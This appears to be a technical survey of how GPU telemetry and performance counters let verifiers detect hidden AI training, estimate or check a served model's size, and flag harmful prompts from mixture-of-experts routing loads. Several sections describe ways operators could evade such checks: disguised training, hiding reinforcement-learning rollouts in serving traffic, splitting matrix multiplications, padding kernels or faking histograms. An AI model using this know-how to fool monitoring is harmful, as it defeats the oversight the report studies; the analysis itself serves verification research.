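The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. A common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, and training software usually stores these and a more precise copy of the weight at four bytes each. Together they take up 96 GB for this model, six times the size of the weights. The optimizer update does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data, so it briefly changes how much power the GPU draws. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) classified workloads from a GPU's supply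 current and found that the optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

The whole cycle takes about 1.3 seconds. By contrast, when the same GPU decodes for one user, it does 16 billion operations every 5.6 milliseconds, about 0.5% of its top speed.

Prefill is harder to tell from training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a token always takes three times as much arithmetic as prefilling it. But a power reading gives energy per second, not per token, and a verifier usually doesn't know how many tokens a GPU has processed. A GPU that prefills 49,000 tokens does as much arithmetic as one that trains on 16,384. They tested 286 ways of running models without training them and found that 101 had an arithmetic intensity in the same range as training. They concluded that a classifier has to use changes in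 the readings over time.

### A classifier built on nine readings

Their own classifier uses nine NVML signals, read once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and traffic in each direction on the link to the host.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs, or about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200.

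| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers; language models of up to 70 billion weights |
| Training disguised as something else | 421 | |
| Inference | 352 | Chatbot models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

They cut each run into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each window. Some are simple, such as average power or the spread of the utilization readings. Others describe patterns, such as whether memory use is climbing or how closely the power resembles its level five seconds earlier.

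The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount. The trees are built from different random samples of the data, so they make somewhat different mistakes, and combining their answers cancels out many of those mistakes. A simpler method that only adds up weighted features classified 89.8% of windows correctly, so combinations of features evidently matter.

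The random forest was 98.2% accurate on held-out runs. It recognized 98.9% of the windows from training workloads and wrongly labeled 3.06% of the other windows as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% figure as a baseline for undisguised workloads, but it covers 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so it seems to include the disguised runs too.

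The classifier also transferred well to new hardware. When it learned from eight of the nine GPU models and was tested on the remaining one, its accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.8% in its table and 99.4% in its text. These scores are higher than the overall 98.2%, probably because many of the same programs ran on several GPU models, so the classifier had often already learned from the software it was tested on. Learning from a single GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% between data center GPUs, but often fell below 50% when the classifier learned from a consumer GPU and was tested on a data center one.

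New software is harder to classify. A version of the classifier trained only on undisguised work averaged 97.6% on programs that were not in its training data. In the hardest setting, where people disguising training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, the classifier detected only 43–87% of the training done with methods it had not been trained on. All of these figures assume that the readings are genuine, and guaranteeing that would take special hardware.

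One reading a second is also too slow to follow the 1.3-second training cycle in the example, because a meter has to take more than two readings per cycle. The cycle would look about 4 seconds long, or disappear if the GPU reports power as a one-second average. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) searched simulated readings from a facility's power meter for the training cycle and needed at least two readings a second. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did well without that many, so it presumably relies mostly on slower patterns.

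The collection has important gaps. No run used more than eight GPUs, and none involved serving many users at once, which is how companies normally deploy language models. The nine signals also don't include traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognize this traffic, but at most it picked up side effects, such as dips in power while GPUs waited for data.

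### False alarms when training is rare

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but what it means for a verifier depends on the base rate, the share of GPUs that are really training. Let p be the base rate, r the share of training windows that the classifier catches and f its false-positive rate. The probability that a flagged window is really training is then

P = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)).

With Rahman and Tajdari's r of 98.9% and f of 3.06%, this gives:

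| Share of GPUs training | Flagged windows that are really training |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The first row is close to the experiment's conditions, where about half of the windows were training. A site that has promised to run only inference would be closer to the bottom row. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs of which 100 are training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 303 in each 30-second window. A single GPU that never trained anything would trigger 88 false alarms a day.

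Because the classifier gives a probability, a verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine out of ten alarms to be correct, and the higher threshold would make the classifier miss more real training.

Waiting before raising an alarm may work better. Over the 120 separate 30-second windows in an hour, the classifier would flag, on average, fewer than 4 on a GPU running only inference and nearly 119 on one that was training throughout. If its mistakes were independent, an hour of readings would almost always be enough to tell the two apart. But an inference job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next as well. At worst, the classifier might misclassify the same 3% of jobs in every window, and waiting wouldn't help. False-alarm rates should therefore be measured over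 whole jobs or days as well as short windows. Kimpson and colleagues do this for their power meter, allowing false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows but in only 0.1% of day-long runs.

Scale also helps distinguish training from inference. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips working for months, and alarms from a thousand neighboring GPUs that all appear to start training at the same moment are much more suspicious than a thousand scattered alarms. But a company may run the same inference software on thousands of GPUs, so a classifier that misidentifies the workload on one could misidentify it on all of them.

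### How varied ordinary work is

The 185 "other" runs in the collection are a small sample of what people do with GPUs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, by Cankur, Austin and colleagues, gives an idea of the full range. It covers 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer for scientific research with about 7,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Perlmutter records DCGM's hardware counters every 10 seconds.

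Many of these jobs would be easy to rule out as AI training. About 44% used only the GPU's units for 64-bit arithmetic, a precision that AI models rarely need. And in about 80% of jobs, memory bandwidth was a tighter limit than arithmetic, whereas training a large model is mostly limited by arithmetic. (Badly optimized training might not be, so a verifier who dismissed all such jobs could miss some.)

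Other signs were less reliable. Tensor cores exist largely for AI, but 18% of jobs used them together with the 64-bit units. Much of that was probably ordinary scientific computing, since the A100's tensor cores can also do 64-bit arithmetic. Jobs also varied greatly in how steadily they used their GPUs. Among jobs with low GPU utilization, about two-thirds had a GPU whose average utilization was less than 30% of its peak, while most jobs with high utilization ran quite steadily. In 12% of the jobs that reserved four GPUs, three of the four were idle.

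Cankur and colleagues didn't label jobs as training or inference, so we can't use their data to measure how often a classifier would be wrong on Perlmutter, but we can use it to see how many ordinary jobs a classifier could misjudge. If a classifier made one decision per job and had a false-positive rate of 3.06%, 75,000 innocent jobs a month would produce about 2,300 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate each of them, perhaps with the more detailed counters described earlier.

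### Classifying work from calls to the driver

A classifier can also use data from the host instead of readings from the chip. *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF* (Gogela, 2025), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference in December 2025, described how to identify GPU work by using eBPF to attach probes to the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside the operating-system kernel. The probes record which driver functions a program calls, how often and when, and these records form a "fingerprint" of the work. Gogela tested the method on training, inference and cryptocurrency mining. The talk's abstract reports high accuracy but gives no figure, so the method is hard to compare with the NVML classifier.

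The method puts probes in the driver shared by all programs that use the GPU in the normal way, so it should cover all of them, including those Nsight Systems can miss because they belong to other users or were already running. But CUDA programs usually launch kernels without calling the probed part of the driver each time, so the fingerprint probably depends more on how a program sets itself up, allocates memory and waits for results than on the arithmetic it does. A new version of the serving software could change that behavior while the model stayed the same, and a classifier might then need new examples.

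### When training is mostly inference

The training described so far repeats a steady cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. Reinforcement learning looks different because the model first writes answers, in a stage called a rollout, and then learns from their scores. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that rollouts use the same software engines as deployed models.

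Rollouts also usually take up most of each step's time. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% for a workload with fairly short answers, and cite earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more.

The proportions are reversed when measured in arithmetic operations. For the 8-billion-weight model, generating a token takes 16 billion operations and training on it once takes 48 billion, so the update accounts for three-quarters of the total (leaving aside scoring). Generation still takes longer because decoding is limited by memory bandwidth. An inspector could therefore conclude that a site did mostly inference by counting GPU-hours, or mostly training by counting operations.

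Training usually uses more power than inference, but the reverse can happen. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centers that fit the usual pattern. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the opposite while training Olmo 3, an open language model, with reinforcement learning. The GPUs that generated answers drew about 600 watts each, while those that updated the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. Morrison and colleagues call the generating side "functionally identical" to large-scale inference. A classifier that associated high power with training would therefore misclassify both groups. One version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier avoids this mistake by ignoring absolute levels when it separates training from inference, but their dataset includes no reinforcement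 learning, so their results don't show how well it would work there.

Much depends on how the operator divides up the GPUs. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, describe three arrangements:

- Generation and updates take turns on the same GPUs.
- They use separate groups of GPUs, and each group waits for the other.
- They use separate groups that work at the same time, with updates learning from answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote.

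When training and inference take turns on the same GPUs, every GPU does some training, so a verifier might be able to detect it. Suppose updates take up 10% of the time, in stretches long enough to fill whole windows. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag about 15 windows an hour, compared with fewer than 4 on a GPU that did only inference and 119 on one that did only training. The difference between 15 and 4 is still visible, but it is much smaller than the difference between 119 and 4, and a few persistent false alarms could hide it.

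Efforts to save energy could make the readings even more unusual. Sharma and colleagues reduced energy use by up to 28% by running GPUs at lower clock speeds, with separate settings for generating answers and updating weights. Clock speed and power are two of the nine signals, so a classifier trained on GPUs at their default settings might misclassify these workloads. But the clock speed could also change every time a GPU moved from generation to updates, and learning to detect these changes might make classification easier.

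When reinforcement learning uses separate groups of GPUs for generation and weight updates, most of the GPUs involved in training never run a backward pass. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with up to 1,920 GPUs for updates and 8,576 for generation. If both groups ran at full size, a perfectly accurate classifier would label 82% of the GPUs as inference. A verifier who took this to mean that 82% of the site was serving users would be wrong, because those GPUs would be generating samples for training.

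The two groups needn't be in the same building. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, describes a system that generates rollouts on GPUs that are already serving users. Companies buy enough serving GPUs for peak demand, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. In one test, serving used only about 19% of the GPUs' computing capacity. ROSE keeps the model serving users and the one generating rollouts in the same GPU's memory, and gives users' requests priority. From outside, the rollouts would look much like extra user traffic.

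Reinforcement learning still differs physically from ordinary serving in how often the GPUs receive new weights. The generating GPUs need them after every update or every few updates, whereas an ordinary server keeps the same weights until the company releases a new version. For the example model, transfers of up to 16 GB reach all the generating GPUs at roughly regular intervals. A verifier might find these transfers in counters for the links between machines, or in writes to memory that serving software normally only reads. But the transfers can be quite small. Gao and colleagues found that over 95% of the weights didn't change from one update to the next, so their system sends only the changes.

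This clue becomes weaker as updates become less frequent. According to *real time rl for composer*, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model on interactions with real users and can release a new version every five hours. Because the rollouts are ordinary user interactions, the GPUs that serve users do the same work whether the company later deletes the conversations or learns from them. A verifier would have to look for training where the updates happen, or trace where the conversations go.

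## Identifying a model and checking its computation from counters

Once a verifier knows that a group of GPUs is running a model rather than training one, it may want to identify the model, or at least check whether it is the one the operator declared. The verifier can't use counters to distinguish a model from a retrained copy, but it can learn a good deal from them about the model's size and structure. Researchers have built several systems that do this.

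### Estimating size from bytes and operations

Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with N weights stored at b bytes each. For each token that a GPU decodes for a single user, then,

bytes read ≈ N·b

operations ≈ 2N.

A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each has 16 GB of weights and, at two operations per weight, needs 16 billion operations. A verifier who measured both could halve the operations to get the number of weights, then divide the bytes by that number to get the bytes per weight.

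The formulas don't account for the token lookup table or the key-value cache. Llama 3.1 8B keeps 525 million of its weights in the lookup table but reads only one row of it at a time, so it reads about 15 GB of weights. The cache adds 131 KB for every earlier token in the text, which hardly matters at 1,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, near the model's limit, the GPU reads 17 GB of cache and does 67 billion operations on it, on top of its work with the weights. A verifier who applied the formulas without adjusting for the cache would conclude that the model had about 42 billion weights of less than a byte each. Counting only the kernels that multiply by weights would avoid this error, but that requires separate readings for each kernel.

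### What blurs the estimate

Batching causes the most trouble. Apart from the cache, a pass for B users reads N·b bytes but does 2N·B operations, because one read of the weights serves them all. That leaves two readings and three unknowns. For example, a pass that reads 16 GB and does 512 billion operations fits any of these:

| Weights | Bytes per weight | Users in the batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
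| 8 billion | 2 | 32 |
| 16 billion | 1 | 16 |
| 32 billion | 0.5 | 8 |

The table also shows why lower precision is a problem. Someone who assumed two-byte weights would underestimate the last model's parameter count by a factor of four.

Suppose each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has 60 experts and uses four per token. With one user, a pass reads 7% of the expert weights. Users in a batch need different experts, however, and if their choices were random and independent, a pass for B users would read a share of

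1 − (1 − 4/60)^B.

That comes to 89% for 32 users and 99% for 64. Large batches complicate the check for dense models, but they would help a verifier find the full size of this one. Real models use some experts more than others, so reaching these percentages would probably take more users than the formula gives.

Speculative decoding lowers the estimate of a model's size based on bytes read and raises the one based on operations. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, the large model checks them all in one pass, and the software keeps those before the first mistake. If the draft model predicts four tokens, a large model with 8 billion weights would process five positions per pass (the four predicted tokens and the one before them), reading 16 GB and doing 80 billion operations. If each pass yields three tokens of the answer on average, that is 5.3 GB and 27 billion operations per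 token. The model would then appear to have 2.7 billion weights based on the bytes, or 13 billion based on the operations.

*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025; since revised) reports tests of eight language models with 311 combinations of batch size, prompt length and answer length. With Llama 3 405B, tensor-core activity was about 60% and memory activity 22% during prefill, against 6% and 49% during decode, so the two phases were easy to tell apart. But the memory activity of Llama 3 70B during decode ranged from 10% to 70% depending on the settings. A verifier could therefore infer little about a model's size from a live server's memory activity without also knowing how the server was set up.

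### Declared and unknown models

Most of these problems are smaller if the operator declares the model. The verifier can then calculate the expected counter readings, or measure them by running the declared model on a test machine, and look for a mismatch with the actual readings. If the operator in the batching example declares 8 billion two-byte weights, only the number of users is unknown. The verifier can work out from the operation count that there are 32 users, and use the byte count to check the declaration.

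A mismatch is more informative than a match, because any model with the declared dimensions will pass, including a retrained copy. A mismatch shows that something differs from the declaration, although the cause may be as harmless as a software update.

Recognizing an undeclared model is harder because the verifier has to search for a model that fits the readings. The verifier can compare them with a library of fingerprints from known models, but this works only if the library includes the model, and it won't include a company's unreleased one. The verifier can instead work out the model's dimensions directly from the readings. This can work for a model nobody has seen before, but it gives only the model's size and shape and doesn't identify which model it is.

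### Checking a claimed size with Wave

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking an operator's claim about the size of a model. The operator may claim that the model is at least a certain size. Customers would want to check this, because a cloud company that charges for a large model could save money by secretly serving a smaller one. If a rule limited the size of models, the operator might instead claim that its model is within the limit.

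The code repository for the paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, shows how a check proceeds:

1. The model generates two tokens, one from prefill and one from decode, while Nsight Compute records counters for each kernel. The check uses the decode token.
2. Scripts extract readings that depend on the model's dimensions, such as the operations in each matrix multiplication and the bytes that the attention input multiplication loads.
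3. A program searches for a model that would break the claim and still produce these readings. If it finds one, the claim fails.

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, makes a simple example. If each token is a list of h numbers inside the model, the attention input matrix is h by 3h. A kernel that loads 6.3 MB of two-byte weights for this multiplication implies that

3h² × 2 bytes = 6.3 MB,

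so h is about 1,024. Each layer has roughly 12h² weights, so 24 layers hold 302 million. Adding 51 million for the token table gives 353 million, about the size of the second-smallest GPT-2.

These proportions vary between designs. The same matrix in Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 by 6,144, so someone who assumed GPT-2's proportions would conclude that h was about 2,900. This is a good reason to search through possible models, as Wave does, instead of relying on one formula.

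Xu and colleagues tested Wave on two consumer GPUs, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080, and on the H100, using GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models of various sizes. They set the claimed minimum size to either 75% or 125% of the model's real size. Wave should raise an alarm at 125%, where the model is smaller than claimed, but not at 75%. These tests don't show whether Wave would catch a provider whose model was only 10% smaller than promised.

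A provider could evade a check based on the maximum by splitting large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. If it split Llama's 4,096 by 4,096 attention output matrix into four, a verifier would find four kernels that each read 8 MB of weights instead of one that reads 34 MB, and might take them for parts of a smaller model. The total doesn't change, so a check that adds up the weights read by all the kernels in a pass is harder to fool. The repository includes 14 test cases for this trick, 13 of which split some or all of the layers at random. All 14 use h = 1,024, a quarter of the width of the Llama example.

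Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's accuracy at 87–93% and describe its task as distinguishing families of inference workloads. The tests in the repository instead check whether a claim about a model's size is true, so the figure may not indicate how often Wave would flag an honest provider's claim as false. sept-usc has published measurements from all three GPUs, along with scripts that calculate the errors and the slowdown.

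Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave reads 24 counters per kernel and has an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, which they attribute to Nsight Compute. At that overhead, inference would take 13 to 54 times as long, and the Llama example would slow from almost 180 tokens a second to between 3 and 14. Kernel replay probably causes much of the slowdown.

Customers wouldn't tolerate that slowdown for long, but a verifier wouldn't need to profile every decode pass. If it could profile one pass in every 1,000, even a 54-fold slowdown would add only about 5% to the total time. The verifier would have to choose the passes unpredictably, because otherwise the provider could switch to the larger model in time for each check.

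A provider could also try to meet a minimum by running a small model and padding it with useless matrix multiplications. To pass a careful check, the padding would have to read as many bytes and do as many operations as the missing weights would require. The two together would then cost about as much as serving the promised model, which removes most of the financial motive for the substitution.

### Comparing a computation with a reference

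An operator might run the right model but skip part of it, or an attacker might tamper with it as it runs. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looks for these changes by comparing counter readings with a reference from a trusted run. Chip designers call such a reference a golden model.

Counter readings from a GPU program vary from run to run because the inputs change, the GPU schedules its threads differently, and other programs interfere. ShadowScope therefore divides the program into segments, usually single kernels, and checks each one separately. To mark the boundaries, the programmer adds a small extra kernel before and after each real one. The extra kernel performs an atomic compare-and-swap, a memory operation that most programs rarely use, so it shows up as a spike in the counter for that operation. The markers can also encode details such as the input size,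 so that the checking program can pick the right reference.

While a kernel runs, CUPTI repeatedly reads four counters. For two of the four attacks tested, the counters tracked instructions, memory reads, memory writes and the marker operation. The checking program then slides the new readings along the reference to find the best alignment and calculates the correlation between the two. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match, and four failed matches in a row raise an alarm.

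Almusaddar and colleagues tried this on two NVIDIA GPUs, a V100 and an RTX 4060:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Average detection rate | Average false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffer overflow | Overwrites a pointer so that the kernel runs other code | 96% | 9% |
| Mind control | Makes a neural network skip layers | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | Accesses memory so intensively that nearby bits flip | 100% | 4% |
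| Slowdown | Abuses a memory protection feature to delay other programs | 100% | 4% |

The mind control attack is the closest to what a verifier might worry about, since a provider could skip layers to save money. In the paper's example, a normal run of a small image classifier shows eight kernels between the markers, and the attacked run is missing the second. Detection ranged from 89% for ResNet-50 to 100% for two other networks. All four networks in this test were image classifiers, much smaller than today's language models.

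Short kernels caused many of the false alarms. The false-alarm rate reached 25% for a sorting program that gave fewer than 20 readings per kernel. Many of the decode kernels in the Llama example last only a few microseconds, so ShadowScope would probably raise false alarms on them too. Other programs on the same GPU also disturb the readings. AlexNet's similarity to its reference (where 1 means identical) fell from 0.98 to 0.90 when a simple program that adds lists of numbers ran beside it.

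Rowhammer can damage a model by flipping bits in its weights. ShadowScope detects the unusual memory traffic that causes the flips rather than the flipped bits themselves. If someone replaced the weights before the program started, the kernels would run as usual and the readings would match the reference.

Almusaddar and colleagues also assume that the attacker works only inside the GPU and can't alter the counters. They further assume that the program's owner is on the defender's side and adds the markers willingly. A verifier who suspects the owner can't make either assumption.

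The software version of ShadowScope slows programs down, though the paper doesn't say by how much. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore propose ShadowScope+, which moves the checking onto the chip. Each multiprocessor would get eight counters of its own, which send readings to a new unit called the Validator. The Validator would add up the readings from all the multiprocessors, compare the totals with a reference stored in GPU memory, and have the GPU stop the kernel if the totals differed too much from it. Neither the CPU nor the driver would take part in the comparison.

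On a simulated GPU based on the GTX 480, this slowed programs by 4.6% on average and by 9.2% in the worst case, a neural network that used memory heavily. The new parts would increase that chip's area by about 0.03%. The GTX 480 is a 2010 design with 15 multiprocessors, while the H100 has 132. A chip maker would also have to decide to build the hardware.

### Recognizing an architecture from totals

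ShadowScope needs a detailed record of how each kernel's readings change over time, but a profiler's totals are enough to recognize a well-known architecture. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of a 2023 attack that uses only these totals and is meant to identify the architecture in a competitor's product.

The attacker runs the product ten times under NVProf, NVIDIA's older profiler, in a mode that discards the order of events. For each kernel, the profile gives the number of launches and the total, average, shortest and longest times. This is often enough to identify the model because NVIDIA's libraries use different kernels for different types and sizes of layer. For example, GoogLeNet spent 32% of its GPU time in one convolution kernel, while InceptionV3, a later network in the same family, spent 39% in a kernel that uses a different convolution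 method.

Anwar and colleagues collected profiles of 90 architectures and trained several kinds of classifier to recognize them. In their main test, which covered 56 image networks and four language models, a random forest identified every architecture correctly. It could do so with only three measurements, all timings of two kernels. A random forest that had only clock speeds, power and temperature was right 61% of the time.

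Changing the environment caused bigger problems. When Anwar and colleagues trained classifiers on one GPU and tested them on another of the same generation, the best was right 71–75% of the time, and the random forest fell below 50%. Switching frameworks, between PyTorch and TensorFlow, reduced the best score to 58–64%, because the two use largely different kernels. Training a random forest on profiles from both frameworks brought accuracy back to 100%. A verifier building a library of fingerprints would therefore need examples from each GPU model and framework, and probably new ones after major software updates. Adding an architecture is quick, though, since most of the classifiers needed only one profile of about a minute.

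InferNet also recognized architectures after retraining. Anwar and colleagues trained classifiers on profiles of networks that sort images into 1,000 categories, then tested them on versions retrained for ten different ones. The random forest was again right every time. A thief can therefore learn which public model a product started from, but the result also confirms that a verifier can't use such a fingerprint to distinguish an approved model from a retrained one.

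The classifiers are also limited to the architectures in their training data. They would label a new design as whichever of these it most resembled. A verifier would have to add a "none of these" label, and would want to test it on architectures left out of the training data.

### Profiling many GPUs without identifying their users

Chip designers want to know what people run on their GPUs, including private models that no public benchmark represents, but users may not want to tell them. McDougall and colleagues designed Penrose to collect counter readings from consenting users' GPUs around the world while hiding which user each reading came from.

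Penrose must first work out which readings belong to the same program. It takes a sequence of 10,000 kernel launches, which would be about 31 tokens of decode in the Llama example, and replaces each kernel with a hash of its machine code. It then applies 100 different hash functions to every run of eight consecutive kernels and keeps the smallest result each function produces across all the runs. If two programs share a fraction J of their distinct runs, each function has a probability J of giving both programs the same smallest result. The share of matching results therefore estimates J, and Penrose treats two sequences as the same program if this estimate exceeds 0.85.

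On 154 test programs, this identified the right one about 95% of the time. With sequences of only 500 kernels, accuracy fell to 77%.

The user's computer collects the counter readings into a histogram, encrypts it, and sends it through Tor, a network that hides where messages come from. An aggregation server adds up the histograms for each program without being able to read them. This is possible because Penrose uses Paillier encryption, which turns a number c into

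Enc(c) = g^c · r^n mod n²,

where g and n are public and r is a new random number each time. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds their exponents, so Enc(a) × Enc(b) is an encryption of a + b. The chip designer holds the only key and receives only the totals. The scheme assumes that the aggregation server and the chip designer follow the rules and don't share what they know with each other.

A histogram can also preserve information that an average loses. In one run of Llama 3 405B, a two-dimensional histogram of tensor-core and memory activity showed two separate clusters, one for prefill and one for decode. Average tensor-core activity was 15%, which on its own could suggest a lightly loaded GPU. The histogram didn't record when each phase happened or how often the phases alternated.

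To keep the slowdown small, Penrose profiles only one kernel in every 10,000 and uses only counters that don't require replay. McDougall and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 0.045% on an A100 at this rate, and 7.55% at one kernel in 1,000. Sampling a tenth as often should reduce the slowdown roughly tenfold, but here it fell about 170-fold, so other workloads may slow down more than the average suggests. The sampled memory readings were accurate, with histograms that differed from complete ones by about 1% on average across the test programs.

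So a monitor can collect detailed counters on working GPUs with acceptable overhead if it reads them rarely enough. But Penrose relies on many people running the same popular programs. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs running 2,000 programs, it covered more than 99% of the programs' kernels within 8 to 24 hours. Each GPU waits until it has 10,000 samples of a program before it sends anything, which takes about 50 minutes for a typical test program. A secret job that ran once for half an hour might therefore never appear in the totals.

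Penrose's privacy is also limited because anyone who has a copy of a public program can run it, calculate its fingerprint and look for matches. A private program's fingerprint is a number that nobody can link to a name. If the developer declared the program and let the verifier calculate the fingerprint from a copy, the verifier could check for it on other machines without seeing the list of kernels each time. To avoid recognition, a developer could add a secret value when compiling the program, which changes its fingerprint. McDougall and colleagues recommend this as a privacy measure.

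They also acknowledge that a malicious user could submit made-up histograms. As one remedy, they suggest having the GPU sign its counter readings with a key built into the chip, like the one the H100 already uses to prove its identity.

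## What GPU readings reveal about individual requests

The readings described so far depend mostly on the model and the machine. In a mixture-of-experts model, some of them also depend on what the user wrote, because the text determines which experts process it. A verifier might use these readings to look for misuse without reading anyone's prompts, but they can also reveal things users want to keep private.

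### How the text affects the launches

In a dense model such as Llama 3.1 8B, two prompts with the same number of tokens lead to the same kernel launches, whatever their text. A mixture-of-experts model adds a small router to each layer. The router takes the list of numbers h that represents a token, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and gets one score per expert:

z = W·h

The token then goes to the k experts with the highest scores. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The token goes to experts 1 and 3, and the layer combines their outputs in proportions that depend on the scores, here 73% and 27%.

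Now take a prompt of ten tokens. Three of them go to experts 1 and 2, six to experts 1 and 3, and one to experts 2 and 3:

| Expert | Tokens | Share of the layer's load | Threads launched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 45% | 9,216 |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 4,096 |
| 3 | 7 | 35% | 7,168 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | None |

The last column assumes that the software runs the experts one at a time and launches 1,024 threads per token. Anyone who knows that figure can divide the number of threads launched for each expert by it to get the exact number of tokens that expert processed. A prompt on a different topic might give loads of 2, 8, 3 and 7 tokens.

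In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the load on each expert varies with a prompt's subject in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts in 26 layers. Loads clearly differed for 353 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about hemophilia, but for only 85 between prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) found that a simple linear classifier could identify the kind of task from the pattern of experts used in another model, OLMoE.

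### How RouteScan works

In May 2026, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, proposed using expert loads to find harmful requests. Their system is for a regulator that wants to check how people use a model but isn't allowed to read prompts or answers. The company serving the model collects the readings and passes on only the totals for each request:

1. During prefill, NVIDIA's Nsight tools record the launch dimensions of each expert's kernels, much as in an ordinary trace. Multiplying the number of blocks by the threads per block gives the thread count.
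2. RouteScan turns the counts in each layer into shares, so that a long prompt doesn't look different from a short one merely because it has more tokens.
3. It adds four statistics per layer that describe how widely the load is spread.
4. It keeps the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts consistently across several training collections.
5. A linear detector multiplies each remaining feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as harmful.

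The example above shows what the four statistics measure. Three of the four experts did some work, so the coverage is 75%. RouteScan also calculates an effective number of experts, exp(H), where

H = −Σ p ln p

and p is each expert's share of the load. Here H is 1.05 and the effective number is 2.85, or 71% of the four experts. It is below 3 because the load is uneven. The other two statistics compare the 75% with the 71%, one by subtraction and one by division. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, this all adds up to 26 × (64 + 4) = 1,768 features per prompt.

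Lv and colleagues first checked that thread counts track expert loads. In 4,923 kernel calls from OLMoE, thread counts rose linearly with token counts. They then tested RouteScan on four open models (DeepSeek-V2 Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20b), each on two types of NVIDIA GPU. The harmful prompts came from published collections that researchers use to test safeguards. For each prompt, Lv and colleagues made a harmless version by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the phrasing. They trained the detector on all but one collection and tested it on the one left out.

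The main reported metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Across the 32 combinations of model, GPU and test collection, RouteScan's AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.9985.

The loads clearly carry some information about harmfulness, but RouteScan may be detecting dangerous words rather than harmful intent, since the twins differ mainly in those words. A novelist's question about poison might contain the same words as a poisoner's, and the tests don't show how RouteScan would score the novelist's. The collections also overlap in subject, so a new collection isn't always a new kind of harm.

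Another test used jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. Lv and colleagues trained the detector on one method of disguise and tested it on two others, where it achieved AUROCs of at least 0.954. But the harmless prompts in this test were not disguised, so the detector could have done well just by recognizing disguised prompts. Harmless requests in the same disguises would have made a better comparison.

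RouteScan also uses only the prefill phase. It therefore can't distinguish a harmful request that the model answered from one that it refused.

### From AUROC to false alarms

AUROC describes how well a detector ranks prompts, whereas a regulator has to pick a threshold and investigate whatever scores above it. Lv and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but their other figures imply the rates below for DeepSeek-V2 Lite on an RTX A6000, if each collection had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts:

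| Collection left out of training | AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 91% | 0.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.976 | 83% | 3.8% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.980 | 87% | 4.2% |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 100% | 22.5% |

The AUROCs are nearly the same, but the false-alarm rates differ by a factor of about 100. On HarmBench, the detector ranked the prompts well but gave too many harmless ones a score above 0.5. A higher threshold would have worked better, but somebody would have to read and label a sample of real prompts to find the right threshold for live traffic.

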